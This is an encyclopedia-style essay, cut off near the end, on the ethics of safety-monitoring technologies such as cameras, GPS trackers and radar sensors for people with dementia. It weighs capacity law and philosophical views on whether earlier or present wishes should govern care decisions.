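# Safety monitoring and autonomy for people with declining mental capacity

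## Declining capacity and the systems that watch

In the care of older people, monitoring means using a device or software to observe a person and report on them to someone else. Families, care homes and hospitals use it mostly for people who might fall, get lost or fail to call for help. Many of these people have dementia, a decline in memory, language, judgment and other thinking abilities severe enough to interfere with daily life. Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* that as the disease becomes more severe, the need for monitoring rises while the ability to consent to it falls. Someone else then has to decide, and the person's own wishes may have changed by then.

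This section uses two invented cases. In the camera case, a woman in good health signs a statement that nobody may ever put a camera in her bedroom. Years later, after she has developed dementia and fallen at night, her daughter mounts a camera on the wardrobe. The woman sometimes waves at it and seems content to have it there.

In the tracker case, a man agrees to wear a GPS tracker if he ever develops dementia, so that he can keep taking his walks alone. He now has dementia and still takes the walks, but most mornings he pulls the tracker off his wrist and leaves it in a drawer.

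The woman once refused the camera but now accepts it, while the man once agreed to the tracker but now refuses it. Following their earlier wishes would mean taking down a camera that bothers nobody and continuing to strap a tracker onto a man who keeps removing it. Following their present wishes would mean leaving the camera up and the tracker off. Someone who wants to use both devices, or neither, is relying on something other than when each wish was expressed, probably a view about safety or privacy.

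### Capacity, one decision at a time

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone can have it for one decision and lack it for another, partly because dementia progresses unevenly. Alzheimer's disease accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of dementia cases, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026), and it often begins with trouble remembering recent conversations, names or events. Confusion, poor judgment and problems with communication may come next, and difficulty speaking comes late. Vascular dementia, which follows damage to the brain's blood vessels, may instead start with slower thinking or difficulty making decisions and planning. In frontotemporal dementia, personality or language changes early, while memory usually remains intact for a while.

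A diagnosis is a poor guide to any one person's condition, though, because most people with dementia have more than one kind of brain damage. In an autopsy study of 447 older people whom doctors had believed to have Alzheimer's dementia, only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone.

A person may forget by evening that anyone mentioned a sensor, yet have reasoned about it quite well at the time. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, interviewed 30 patients and 30 healthy controls about a hypothetical treatment. They scored four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. Only understanding differed significantly, and the gap was small (patients averaged 5.08 points out of 6, controls 5.50). A study this small could miss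 a modest loss in the other abilities, and it excluded everyone with moderate or severe disease. Still, its results don't support the idea that an early diagnosis ends a person's say in decisions.

The legal test in England and Wales covers much the same abilities. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, adults are presumed to have capacity until someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. According to the government's notes on the Act, the test concerns the particular decision rather than a general ability to make decisions.

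Suppose a care home proposes putting a small radar unit on a resident's bedroom wall to alert the night staff if she falls. She needs to know roughly what it detects, who gets the alert and whether it keeps a record. She also needs to know the foreseeable consequences of saying yes or no, including how long she would probably lie on the floor after a fall before anyone helped her up.

- **Understand.** The staff must explain all this in a way that suits her, with simple words, pictures or the unit itself in her hand. Such aids may not do much: Vossberg and colleagues showed half of their patients a brain scan, a diagram and a medicine box, and scores did not improve significantly.
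- **Retain.** She has to hold the information long enough to decide. The Act accepts a short period, so if she agrees at eleven and has forgotten the unit by lunch, she may still have made a valid decision.
- **Weigh.** She has to set the risk of lying on the floor against her dislike of being observed, and treat both as facts about her own life. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for investigators, separates comprehension from this kind of appreciation. A resident might explain correctly that the unit calls a nurse when somebody falls, and then insist, after three falls in a month, that falling is not something that happens to her.
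- **Communicate.** Speech, sign language or any other means will do.

If she understands all of this and still says no, the Act does not let anyone treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. According to the investigators' guide, assessors may set a higher standard when a decision carries more risk.

Capacity also comes and goes. People with Alzheimer's have good days and bad days, as the Alzheimer's Association notes, and in dementia with Lewy bodies (clumps of protein in the brain's neurons) symptoms may change dramatically within a day. The usual advice, repeated in *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, is to assess people when they are least confused. That works for an operation, which happens once, but a bedroom sensor runs every night, including nights when the person who agreed to it would not recognise it. This is presumably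 why researchers who ask people with dementia to wear devices for months often recommend checking at intervals that they can still consent and are still willing, as *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* describes.

### How the systems work

Every monitoring system uses a physical signal to make a guess about a person and sends that guess to someone. Systems vary widely in how much information they collect in the process and how much they keep.

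**Pressure mats and bed alarms** infer the least about a person. A mat on the floor beside the bed sets off a buzzer or a carer's pager when someone steps on it. It cannot distinguish the resident from a visitor, and it need not store anything. A piezoelectric sensor under the mattress produces a voltage under pressure and detects finer movement. Its software works out whether the person is lying or sitting, can estimate stages of sleep, and alerts staff when someone seems to be getting up. Lahr and colleagues describe a geriatric ward where such a system was good at detecting attempts to leave the bed, but with 32% false alarms. They also want staff to respond to the alarm by helping people do what they got up to do, instead of sending them back to bed.

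**Wearables** take readings from the body. A wristband typically has an accelerometer to measure movement, and often a light sensor that reads the pulse from changes in blood volume under the skin. Some devices also measure skin conductance, which changes with stress. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) mentions socks with electrodes that do this. Software infers steps, a probable fall or the beginnings of agitation from these signals and notifies a carer, usually through a phone app that also keeps the history.

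A GPS tracker needs only its position, which it calculates from satellite signals and sends over the mobile network to a server, where a relative can look it up. With many trackers, the relative can also draw a boundary on a map and get an alert when the wearer crosses it. If the server keeps a record of every journey, the family of the man in the tracker case will learn much more than whether he is lost.

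All of this depends on his wearing the tracker. Kadem and colleagues report that people with dementia forget, remove or resist wearables because of confusion, discomfort or stigma. A study quoted in *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence* reports that some forget why they are being monitored, become anxious at being watched, and disable or break the equipment. The man's gesture is therefore hard to interpret. He may have changed his mind about the tracker or forgotten that he agreed to it, or the strap may itch. Whatever the reason, he can take the tracker off, which he couldn't do with a ceiling sensor.

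**Cameras** capture the most information, but they vary in what they transmit. The simplest send live video to a screen that a nurse or relative watches. Others use computer vision software that finds the body in each frame, classifies its posture and sends an alert only when the person appears to have fallen. This software can run inside the camera, so that no video leaves the room. Some cameras record only depth, the distance to each surface, which makes faces unrecognisable. Others estimate heart rate from slight changes in skin colour.

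Lahr and colleagues consider video far less troubling when software uses it only to detect falls as they happen than when it plays on a television in the nurses' room, where visitors might see it. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* that software calibrated on younger or healthier bodies may misread how frail people move. In the camera case, the device on the wardrobe might stream to the daughter's phone and store a month of footage, or it might store none. The woman's statement covers both, though she may have pictured only one when she signed it.

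**Radar and acoustic sensors** monitor people without recording images. A radar unit emits radio waves, which pass through clothing and work in the dark, and measures their reflections. Large changes in the reflections indicate that someone is walking or has fallen, and very small rhythmic changes show breathing and heart rate. Lidar works similarly but uses laser pulses. Radar detects falls reliably with few false alarms in laboratories, but Lahr and colleagues report that more than half of the alarms in nursing homes may be false.

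*老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (Lin and Le, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes one alert from a radar unit in the home of an older woman in Wuxi. At 1:10 a.m. the unit reported that she had left her bed. An operator saw that nobody was near the device, rang her three times without an answer, and called her family at 1:15. They found her in the living room, where she had slipped and grazed herself, which the radar had not detected. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29.

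Acoustic sensors are microphones with software that detects sounds such as a thud or a cry. They also pick up conversation, so it matters whether the device discards the audio after classifying it or uploads it to a company's server.

**Home sensors that learn a routine** monitor the household more than the body. The simplest version applies a fixed rule. People's Daily's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that in a district of Hefei, in eastern China, door sensors in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone alert a community worker when a door has not moved for 24 hours. Guangzhou fits a separate model to each home, using its past water and electricity consumption. The model flags long gaps and sudden surges in use, and a local worker then calls.

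Lin and Le describe one such alert, triggered by two hours of continuous water use at the home of a 76-year-old man who had left a tap dripping while he stayed with relatives. Trips and hospital stays also set off false alarms. Officials return the result of every check to the utilities, which use it to retrain the model. The scheme is voluntary, and some older people have raised worries about the data. A system like this can only detect an unusual day by comparing it with ordinary ones, so it has to store a good deal about how someone lives.

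Information from any of these systems may reach more people than the monitored person expects. Lahr and colleagues list curious relatives, service providers, and manufacturers who want data to improve their products. They add that the data may not be stored at all, or may be kept on a poorly regulated server abroad. In *Using surveillance in your care service*, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, treats monitoring for safety as part of a person's care and recordings as information about that person. *Protect people's privacy when you use surveillance*, also from the CQC, advises services to prefer sensor statistics to video and to let people switch equipment off at certain times. The evidence is mixed on whether the devices prevent enough harm to justify these intrusions on privacy.

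### Deciding for someone who cannot

When a person lacks capacity for a decision, a surrogate makes it for them. The surrogate may be a relative, a professional, or someone the person appointed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes three bases for the surrogate's decision. An advance directive is an instruction the person gave, while they had capacity, for a time when they would lack it, though some directives only name a surrogate. Substituted judgment means deciding as the person would in the present circumstances if they still had capacity. Best interests means choosing what is best for the person, all things considered.

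The orthodox legal view ranks three standards for surrogate decisions. A surrogate should follow an advance directive if its instructions apply. Without one, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, drawing on the person's past choices and values. The surrogate should decide by the person's best interests only if nobody can discover their earlier wishes or they never had capacity.

In English law, by contrast, the Mental Capacity Act requires every surrogate to act in the person's best interests. The surrogate must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and in particular anything they wrote down while they had capacity. The Act does not set out which should take priority when past and present wishes and feelings conflict. It makes an advance decision binding only if the person is refusing specified treatment from someone providing health care. The woman's statement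 about cameras would therefore count for a lot but probably not settle the matter, and the man's agreement could not bind him as an advance decision because it is not a refusal.

A surrogate who applied the orthodox ranking strictly would take the camera down and keep the tracker on. But the ranking best suits the patients for whom the law first developed it, such as those in a persistent vegetative state, who have no new wishes that could conflict with their old ones. The woman who waves at the camera and the man with the drawer plainly have current wishes, and people disagree about what a surrogate owes them.

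Defenders of precedent autonomy hold that decisions a person made while they had capacity should still govern after they lose it. Others give priority to the person's present wishes, since the person as they are now has to live with the camera or the strap. Advocates of supported decision-making want the people around someone with dementia to help them reach and express their own decision instead of making it for them. Those who put protection first hold that whoever is responsible for the person's safety may overrule both past and present wishes when the danger is serious enough.

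## The view that earlier decisions should govern

The best-known defence of precedent autonomy comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia, he discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik had got to know. Margo painted the same picture every day, read the pages of her mystery novel in no apparent order and could not remember people's names. Firlik described her as "one of the happiest people I have ever known".

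Dworkin imagines that Margo had once signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now develops a curable illness. (Bae (2018) specifies pneumonia in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*.) Dworkin concludes that the doctors should follow the directive and let her die, even though treatment would let her return to her painting. He knew that many readers would recoil from this, and he gave two arguments for it, one based on what is good for Margo and the other on her autonomy.

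### What is good for Margo

Dworkin divides a person's interests into experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. For example, people play golf because they like it, and someone who doesn't like golf is not making a mistake. Critical interests concern what a person thinks makes a life worth living, such as keeping a friendship, finishing a piece of work or living with dignity. A critical interest can be satisfied without the person feeling anything. For example, a father wants his daughter to thrive, which is more than wanting to believe that she is thriving.

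Dworkin puts critical interests ahead of experiential ones when the two conflict. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, describe his ranking as lexical, meaning that no amount of pleasant experience can outweigh a critical interest. They add that other philosophers have tried to soften this ranking with a sliding scale.

Margo has experiential interests, but she can no longer think about how her life is going as a whole, so she has no current opinion about her critical interests. According to Carter's reconstruction of the argument in *Advance Directives* (2022), Dworkin holds that she still has critical interests because they concern her entire life, including the decades before she became ill. Her directive records the last view she formed about them, so her doctors act in her best interests by following it. Kindness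 and respect for her autonomy are also reasons to follow it.

### Why authority stays with the earlier self

The argument from autonomy starts from the question of why healthy people should be allowed to make decisions that look bad for them. One answer, which Dworkin calls the evidentiary view, is that people generally know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because she wrote it about circumstances she had never been in. Her present wishes would also carry little weight.

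Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because people also respect choices that the chooser admits are against his own interests. For example, some smokers wish they didn't smoke, and some patients turn down treatment they need so that others can have it. Dworkin instead proposes the integrity view, on which autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives according to their own character and values. In *Life's Dominion* he defines autonomy as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". Many people have this ability but use it poorly. Someone with advanced dementia no longer has it, and in Dworkin's view, deferring to what she wants now does not protect it.

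Even so, her earlier decisions might no longer hold now that she has lost the ability that gave them their force. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) argues that they still hold. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. If he loses his nerve and pleads for blood while in his right mind, Dworkin says, his doctors should give it to him.

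Suppose that the accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, and he demands the transfusion in that state. His doctors expect him to recover and to be appalled. Dworkin thinks they would violate his autonomy by giving him the blood. Yet they should give blood to a Witness who pleads for it in his right mind, even if he will certainly regret it tomorrow. Since both men would regret the transfusion, the difference must be that the deranged man is unable to revoke his earlier decision. On this account, a decision stands until the person who made it revokes it while still able to, and someone with severe dementia is no longer able to.

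The step from derangement to dementia is the weakest part of this argument. The Witness will recover and have to live with what his doctors did, whereas Margo will never regain the outlook she had when she signed her directive. Dworkin treats the Witness's expected recovery only as confirmation that he had not changed his mind. A reader who gives that recovery more weight can agree with Dworkin about the Witness and still think Margo's pneumonia should be treated.

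Dworkin says that his argument has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment he once refused, respect for his autonomy requires his doctors to say no. They may be unable to refuse, and they may have good reasons for giving in, but giving in would violate his autonomy.

The philosopher Karin Jongsma has more recently defended this view by distinguishing values people choose to give up from values they lose. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may choose to stop valuing running and find other values. A person with dementia does not choose what she forgets, so Jongsma would not let the values that survive take priority over the ones she held before. In *The problem of value change*, Sergeant (2024) replies with the case of Carl, a teacher who had nursed his grandmother through dementia and asked for no life-extending care if he stopped recognising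 his family. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness, and he loses the wish along with it.

Carl did not choose this change, yet surely nobody should hold him to his old wish. This is a good objection to Jongsma but not to Dworkin. Carl can still run his own life, so his new wish is a fresh exercise of autonomy, whatever caused it.

### Whether anyone can still serve a past interest

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already criticized the American courts for giving priority to what patients used to want. She argues that people who have lost capacity can no longer value having once exercised their rights, so they gain nothing when others follow their old preferences, and may well suffer for it. The underlying idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present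 and the future. It may be sad that some of a patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but it is too late for a surrogate to serve them.

Dworkin's distinction supplies an answer. Experiential interests do expire in the way Dresser describes. Giving a grown woman dolls because she loved them at six is pointless if she would get no pleasure from them today. Critical interests do not expire this way, because their satisfaction never depended on anybody feeling it. Dworkin's example is a sailor who cared about his beautiful wooden boat. After he dies, it still makes sense for someone to preserve the boat for his sake.

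He also denies that Margo's critical interests are past in the relevant sense, because the interests people set for themselves while autonomous are their most important ones and remain so for as long as the person survives. The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, contrasts dementia with religious conversion. Saul's old values stopped mattering when he became Paul because he revoked them, whereas a person with dementia has not revoked her values, which have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

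The boat example is a good reply to the claim that past interests can no longer be served, but it does less to show that they should take priority. Preserving the boat takes nothing from the sailor, because he is dead, while following Margo's directive deprives her of the rest of a life she enjoys. The example also doesn't refute Dresser's claim in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), her response to the book, that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

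### The camera and the tracker

Patients usually feel medical treatment, but monitoring can go unnoticed. Dresser describes Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man in a nursing home who at times fought his dialysis so hard that staff had to sedate him heavily. If the woman in the camera case did not notice the camera on her wardrobe, it would not change her experience of her nights at all. She sometimes waves at it, which suggests mild pleasure if anything. The case against the camera therefore rests almost entirely on her critical interest in privacy.

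Dresser would give that interest very little weight if the woman's dementia were severe. She writes that privacy and dignity matter to most competent people, but that it is "nonsense" to say they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. She wants surrogates to decide according to the patient's present interests, which would mean keeping the camera if it benefits the woman at all.

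On Dworkin's view, by contrast, the camera violates the woman's privacy whether or not she minds, and her daughter should take it down. Most people think that a hidden camera in a healthy woman's bedroom wrongs her even if she never finds it, so they already accept that a person's privacy can be violated without her feeling watched. *Cameras on beds* (2019), which draws on a survey of care facilities, treats the risk to residents' privacy and dignity as an ethical problem in its own right.

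This conclusion depends on why she refused, though. If she just hated the thought of being watched, her interest was experiential and may have ended when the discomfort did. Bae suggests reading a directive as a conditional and checking whether what the person feared has happened. Suppose the woman wrote her statement because she did not want strangers to see her undressed. Her refusal might not cover a depth sensor that sends only fall alerts, but a live stream to her daughter's phone might be close to what she was refusing.

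She may have cared even more about staying in her own home, which is also a critical interest, and her daughter will only let her live there with a camera. Ranking critical interests above experiential ones does not settle a conflict between two critical interests. And if the only reason for the camera is to spare her the pain and fear of lying on the floor until morning, a lexical ranking would never justify it, however long she lay there. This is hard to accept, which is a reason to prefer some version of the sliding scale.

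In the tracker case, Dworkin's view favours the man's earlier agreement. That agreement is a better example of precedent autonomy than the woman's statement, because Dworkin requires an actual decision made with the present circumstances in mind. The man was thinking about dementia when he agreed. The woman may not have been when she wrote, in good health, that nobody may "ever" install a camera.

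The argument for acting on his decision is weaker in another way. Wijsbek and Nys distinguish between ignoring a refusal and failing to carry out a request. In their view, treating someone against her will always violates her autonomy, but declining to end a patient's life at her request does not. They are writing about killing, so the distinction may not fully apply to a wristband. Still, the daughter who leaves the camera up is doing something her mother forbade, while the man's family, if they leave his tracker in the drawer, are only failing to use a permission he gave them.

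He also agreed to wear the tracker without saying what should happen if he resisted. The Dutch patient whose case Wijsbek and Nys discuss was more explicit. She signed a form accepting that a doctor might act on her request for euthanasia even if she might have changed her mind by then. In 2016, when she had severe dementia, a geriatrician asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. The geriatrician ended her life anyway and was acquitted, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2020. The ruling gives less support to Dworkin's verdict on Margo than it might appear to, because this woman was suffering terribly and her experiential interests also favored following her directive.

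Making the man wear the tracker also burdens him, because he feels the strap every day, and burdens whoever has to put it back on. Dworkin allows that people with dementia may become so agitated when thwarted that opposing them does more harm than good. He presents this as a reason separate from autonomy, so a family that gave in would be sparing the man distress by setting aside his earlier decision. Impact Ethics' *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (2026) gives present behaviour a larger role. It recommends that care homes keep revisiting the decision to track a resident in light of his continuing assent or dissent, and points out that overstretched care staff must enforce the tracking and soothe the distress it causes.

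His family could avoid the daily struggle by sewing a tracker into his coat. He wouldn't notice it, and on Dworkin's view his earlier agreement would still count in favour of tracking him. But he agreed to wear a tracker, and it isn't obvious that this agreement covers one he doesn't know about.

### How severe the dementia has to be

This view does not apply to everyone with dementia. Dworkin accepts that a person may lose the ability to make a complicated medical decision and still manage everyday ones, and that such a loss does not mean earlier decisions should govern. He describes people with mild dementia whose choices are reasonably stable, fit the life they led before, and are no more inconsistent than anyone else's. These people are still in charge of their lives. If the woman with the camera is one of them, her daughter should ask her what she wants now, and her old statement does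 not override that. Many people with moderate dementia may be in the same position.

The Mental Capacity Act tests capacity for one decision at a time, whereas Dworkin asks whether a person has the general capacity to see particular decisions as part of a whole life. A resident might understand and weigh the facts about a bedroom sensor well enough to satisfy the Act, yet have lost this broader capacity. Under the Act the decision is hers, but on Dworkin's theory she has no autonomy-based right to make it. He also denies that someone who is lucid only now and then, and wants very different things each time, has autonomy "periodically", so his theory is an awkward fit for people whose dementia fluctuates.

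Anyone who applies the test must also decide how to treat a change of mind. Dworkin says that choices "radically discontinuous" with a person's earlier values may perhaps show that she has lost the capacity for autonomy. A surrogate who took that suggestion too far could treat the woman's new ease with the camera as proof that she lacks the capacity to change her mind about it. Carter objects that illness, bereavement and chance also upend the plans of people without dementia, who often stop caring about things that once seemed central to who they were.

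Most people also never make the kind of decision Dworkin requires, and for them, he says, precedent autonomy "plays no part". A daughter who knows only that her mother always drew the curtains can't claim to be following her mother's decision about cameras. She can still treat the habit as evidence of her mother's best interests, since critical interests do not depend on having made such a decision.

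The theory also assumes that the person who signed is the same person who now has dementia, and Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would not hold otherwise. Other critics accept this assumption but set the threshold lower, at the ability to value anything at all.

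## The view that the person as they are now should govern

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) agrees with most of what Dworkin says but disputes one premise in each of his arguments: that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and that they are no longer capable of autonomy. If she is right, many people whom Dworkin would hold to their old decisions are still entitled to make new ones.

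### The ability to value

Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them in the complicated circumstances of real life. Dworkin's definition of autonomy combines the two. Alzheimer's disease often takes away the ability to act on values but leaves the values in place. A woman in the middle stages may still be convinced that helping others is good, but her short-term memory may be too poor for her to work out whom to help or how. On Dworkin's view, she no longer runs her own life. Jaworska thinks that having values matters most for autonomy, and that the woman's surrogate should help her act on them.

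Jaworska, as Carter summarises her account, distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. People who value something think their values are correct, their sense of self-worth depends on those values, and they care about the thing itself and not just the experience of having it. A man would be ashamed to stop caring about his daughter, but not to stop wanting biscuits. Valuing doesn't require an opinion about one's life as a whole, so many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's can still do it. According to Franklin-Hall's *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024), Jaworska later lowered the threshold to the capacity to care, meaning a strong and lasting emotional attachment that need not involve judging what is good.

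On this view, a person's present values determine what is good for her as long as she can value anything, and conflicting earlier values no longer count. Someone who once refused life-prolonging treatment because she prized independence above everything may now care mostly about her family. Jaworska would have her treated. The same reasoning can count against treatment. Jaworska describes a Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had considered it unacceptable to withhold life-saving care for any reason. Alzheimer's destroyed most of his beliefs, and after his wife died he said he was ready to die. If present values govern, his former faith is no longer a reason to keep him alive.

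The woman in the camera case almost certainly still values something, so her old refusal would not bind her daughter. But she hasn't approved the camera just by not minding it, because that is different from valuing it. Her daughter would have to work out what her mother cares about now, which might be company, or being left in peace while she dresses, and judge the camera by that.

Franklin-Hall objects that Jaworska's threshold makes a person's earlier values lose their authority and then regain it. His example is Ms. Bell, who used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family. At 85, with dementia, she enjoys giving them away to neighbours. On Jaworska's view, her old wish has no weight because she still cares about making other people happy. But if by 88 she can't be said to care about anything, her surrogate must go back to her earlier values, and passing the heirlooms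 on within the family becomes good for her again. Her daughter could have predicted this when Ms. Bell was 85 and still giving them away.

It would be more consistent to say that such values never count or that they count throughout. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, argues that they never count towards what is good for someone. Her example is Rupina, who knew a good deal about Alzheimer's when she made a directive refusing all treatment for fatal conditions if she developed the disease. Rupina now has Alzheimer's, is content most of the time and has told her caregivers she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her if she caught pneumonia. Satisfying the old desire wouldn't necessarily be good for Rupina just because she was competent when she formed it, since people sometimes get what they wanted on reflection and find they are no better off.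 Hawkins takes no position on whether doctors should follow the directive anyway out of respect for autonomy. Her argument therefore challenges Dworkin's claim about Margo's interests but not his claim about her autonomy.

Franklin-Hall thinks a lost value still counts if the person can no longer understand why she held it, because she never revised it. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's remark that "the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall's view is close to Jongsma's, but it works better in the case of Carl, the teacher who forgot his grandmother's dementia, because someone could tell him about it and he could reconsider.

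In another of Franklin-Hall's examples, Mr. Amato lives fairly contentedly in a care facility, where he walks around half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The administrators have decided not to worry about this because he doesn't seem to mind. His children know he used to consider privacy essential to living with dignity. Even if he can no longer feel why privacy mattered, Franklin-Hall would still count it among his interests, along with the friendships he enjoys now.

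In the case of the camera, this means finding out whether the woman can still understand why she once refused it. If she can, and no longer objects, she has changed her mind. If she can't, her refusal still matters, though perhaps less than what she cares about today. This approach is more plausible than disregarding either her earlier or her current values. Her daughter may be able to respect both, for instance by replacing the camera with a sensor that records no images, which would take away nothing her mother now values.

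### The ability to choose

Some people with dementia may no longer value anything in Jaworska's sense but still make choices, such as pushing away a spoon or reaching for the blue cardigan. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2004 response to Dworkin that the ability to make such choices deserves protection too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a key point of autonomy is controlling one's own experience by acting on one's own choices, and that people who can still do this should be able to continue. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a similar right, based on the "sense of liberty" that present autonomy provides.

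Defenders of the earlier self can reply that these are mere preferences. They can grant that people's control over their experience is important, and still hold that a decision expressing someone's values has a different kind of importance, which takes precedence when the two conflict. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) defends the earlier self using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should move one to act. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette may want not to act on the craving. The paper argues that someone who has lost the capacity for such volitions can't meaningfully reject her earlier commitments, so in most cases her earlier preferences should take precedence.

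This reply is persuasive when a considered value is at stake. People often disown their cravings and sometimes ask friends to hold them to a resolution. But much of daily care involves no such conflict, since hardly anyone at fifty has a considered view about what to wear at eighty. The reply also gives too much weight to small things done in the name of a large value. The man may have agreed to wear a tracker because he was deeply attached to his walks, but that attachment hardly justifies overpowering him every morning to fasten one particular strap.

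Shiffrin's argument supports the man much more strongly than it supports keeping the camera. The man takes the tracker off, and whoever straps it back on overrides his will about his own body. The woman has only put up with a camera that her daughter installed, so taking it down would not override her will unless she had grown fond of it.

A tracker sewn into the man's coat is harder to judge. It leaves his wrist free, so he has the experience he wants. But if he doesn't want anyone to follow him, he only seems to be getting what he wants.

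### Whether the earlier person is someone else

In 1986, Dresser raised the more radical possibility that the person who signed the directive no longer exists. This relies on the psychological account of identity, which holds that people persist through the continuity of their mental lives. On that account, if dementia breaks the continuity, the patient is now a different person, and the signer has no more right to direct the patient's care than a stranger would.

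The philosopher David DeGrazia calls this the "someone else problem", and he and a co-author answer it in *Personal Identity Theory*. They imagine Mary, who at sixty refuses life-extending treatment if she can ever no longer dress, wash or walk by herself, or recognise the people she loves. At seventy-five she has reached that state. She seems to enjoy being dressed, fed and talked to, and then she catches pneumonia.

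The chapter defines a person as a being who understands herself as having a life story. By this definition, Mary was a person at sixty and is not one at seventy-five. It follows that there are two individuals only if Mary is *essentially* a person, meaning that she could not exist without being one. The same principle would imply that nobody was ever a newborn baby, because newborns have no life story, and that people with early dementia who dread the late stages are dreading something that will happen to somebody else.

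DeGrazia and his co-author find it more plausible that people are essentially living human animals, or else beings with the capacity for consciousness. Mary has always been the same animal and capable of consciousness, so on either account she is the person who wrote the directive. Jaworska points out in her encyclopedia entry that people might be defined by their psychology even if they are not essentially persons, in which case a drastic enough psychological change would end their existence. DeGrazia's reply therefore depends on one of his preferred accounts being true. Both accounts fit how most families think, since a daughter who visits her mother in a nursing home believes the woman she is visiting is still her mother.

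In *Deciding for Others* (1990), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock tried to preserve the earlier self's authority even if she has ceased to exist. They accept that nobody else may take over her successor's affairs if the successor is still a person. If not, they give the earlier self "something like a property right" over the successor, presumably like the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. But unlike a corpse, someone who has lost her life story may still be frightened by a strap on her wrist, so Buchanan and Brock would need a further argument to extend property rights to a being with experiences. Their proposal probably doesn't apply to the man who sets off on his own walk or the woman who waves at the camera, because both may well still be persons.

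In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan weakens the earlier self's claim without saying that anyone has ceased to exist. He argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological ties between two stages of a life weaken. Severe Alzheimer's leaves few such ties, so the earlier self's interests, however important they were, don't carry over as important interests of the patient.

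McMahan's view supports the present self as long as she is still a person. When she is not, he favours the earlier self, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous, her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life, and someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, finds McMahan's conclusions remarkably similar to Dworkin's. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, argue the opposite, that after large psychological changes, prior wishes may become obsolete when autonomy can't be restored.

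DeGrazia thinks the earlier person is tied closely enough to the later stage if she saw it as part of her own life and cared about it, as Mary did when she planned for it. He and his co-author argue that demanding more would invalidate directives as soon as patients lost the sense of their own story, which is one of the situations people write directives for. Jaworska replies that this makes a person's stake in her future partly a matter of choice. Nobody acquires a stake in a stranger's life by writing the stranger into their own story, and she thinks the same applies to a future self.

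Jaworska suggests, in an unpublished paper that her entry summarises, that surrogates should compare how vital the earlier and later selves' interests are. If a woman had preferred to die only because she didn't want to complicate her relations with relatives she cared little about, her later interest in living should prevail, even if she is no longer a person. More controversially, Jaworska thinks it should prevail over a serious wish to keep the story of one's life intact, because a period of dementia at the end can do only so much damage to a life that went well. She considers survival more vital than preserving that story, and the patient still has an active interest in surviving.

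This comparison protects the present self when the earlier one wanted to die, but in monitoring cases it can count against what the present self is doing. The man's most vital interest may be in not dying of cold in a ditch. If the tracker would help prevent that, this interest outweighs his irritation at the strap. The woman's interest in not lying on the floor all night is probably more vital than her interest in a kind of privacy she no longer misses.

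### Which preferences are authentic

In the *Hastings Center Report* in early 2022, Matilda Carter proposed replacing the principles of autonomy and beneficence with the single question of what the person would authentically prefer, given their settled dispositions now.

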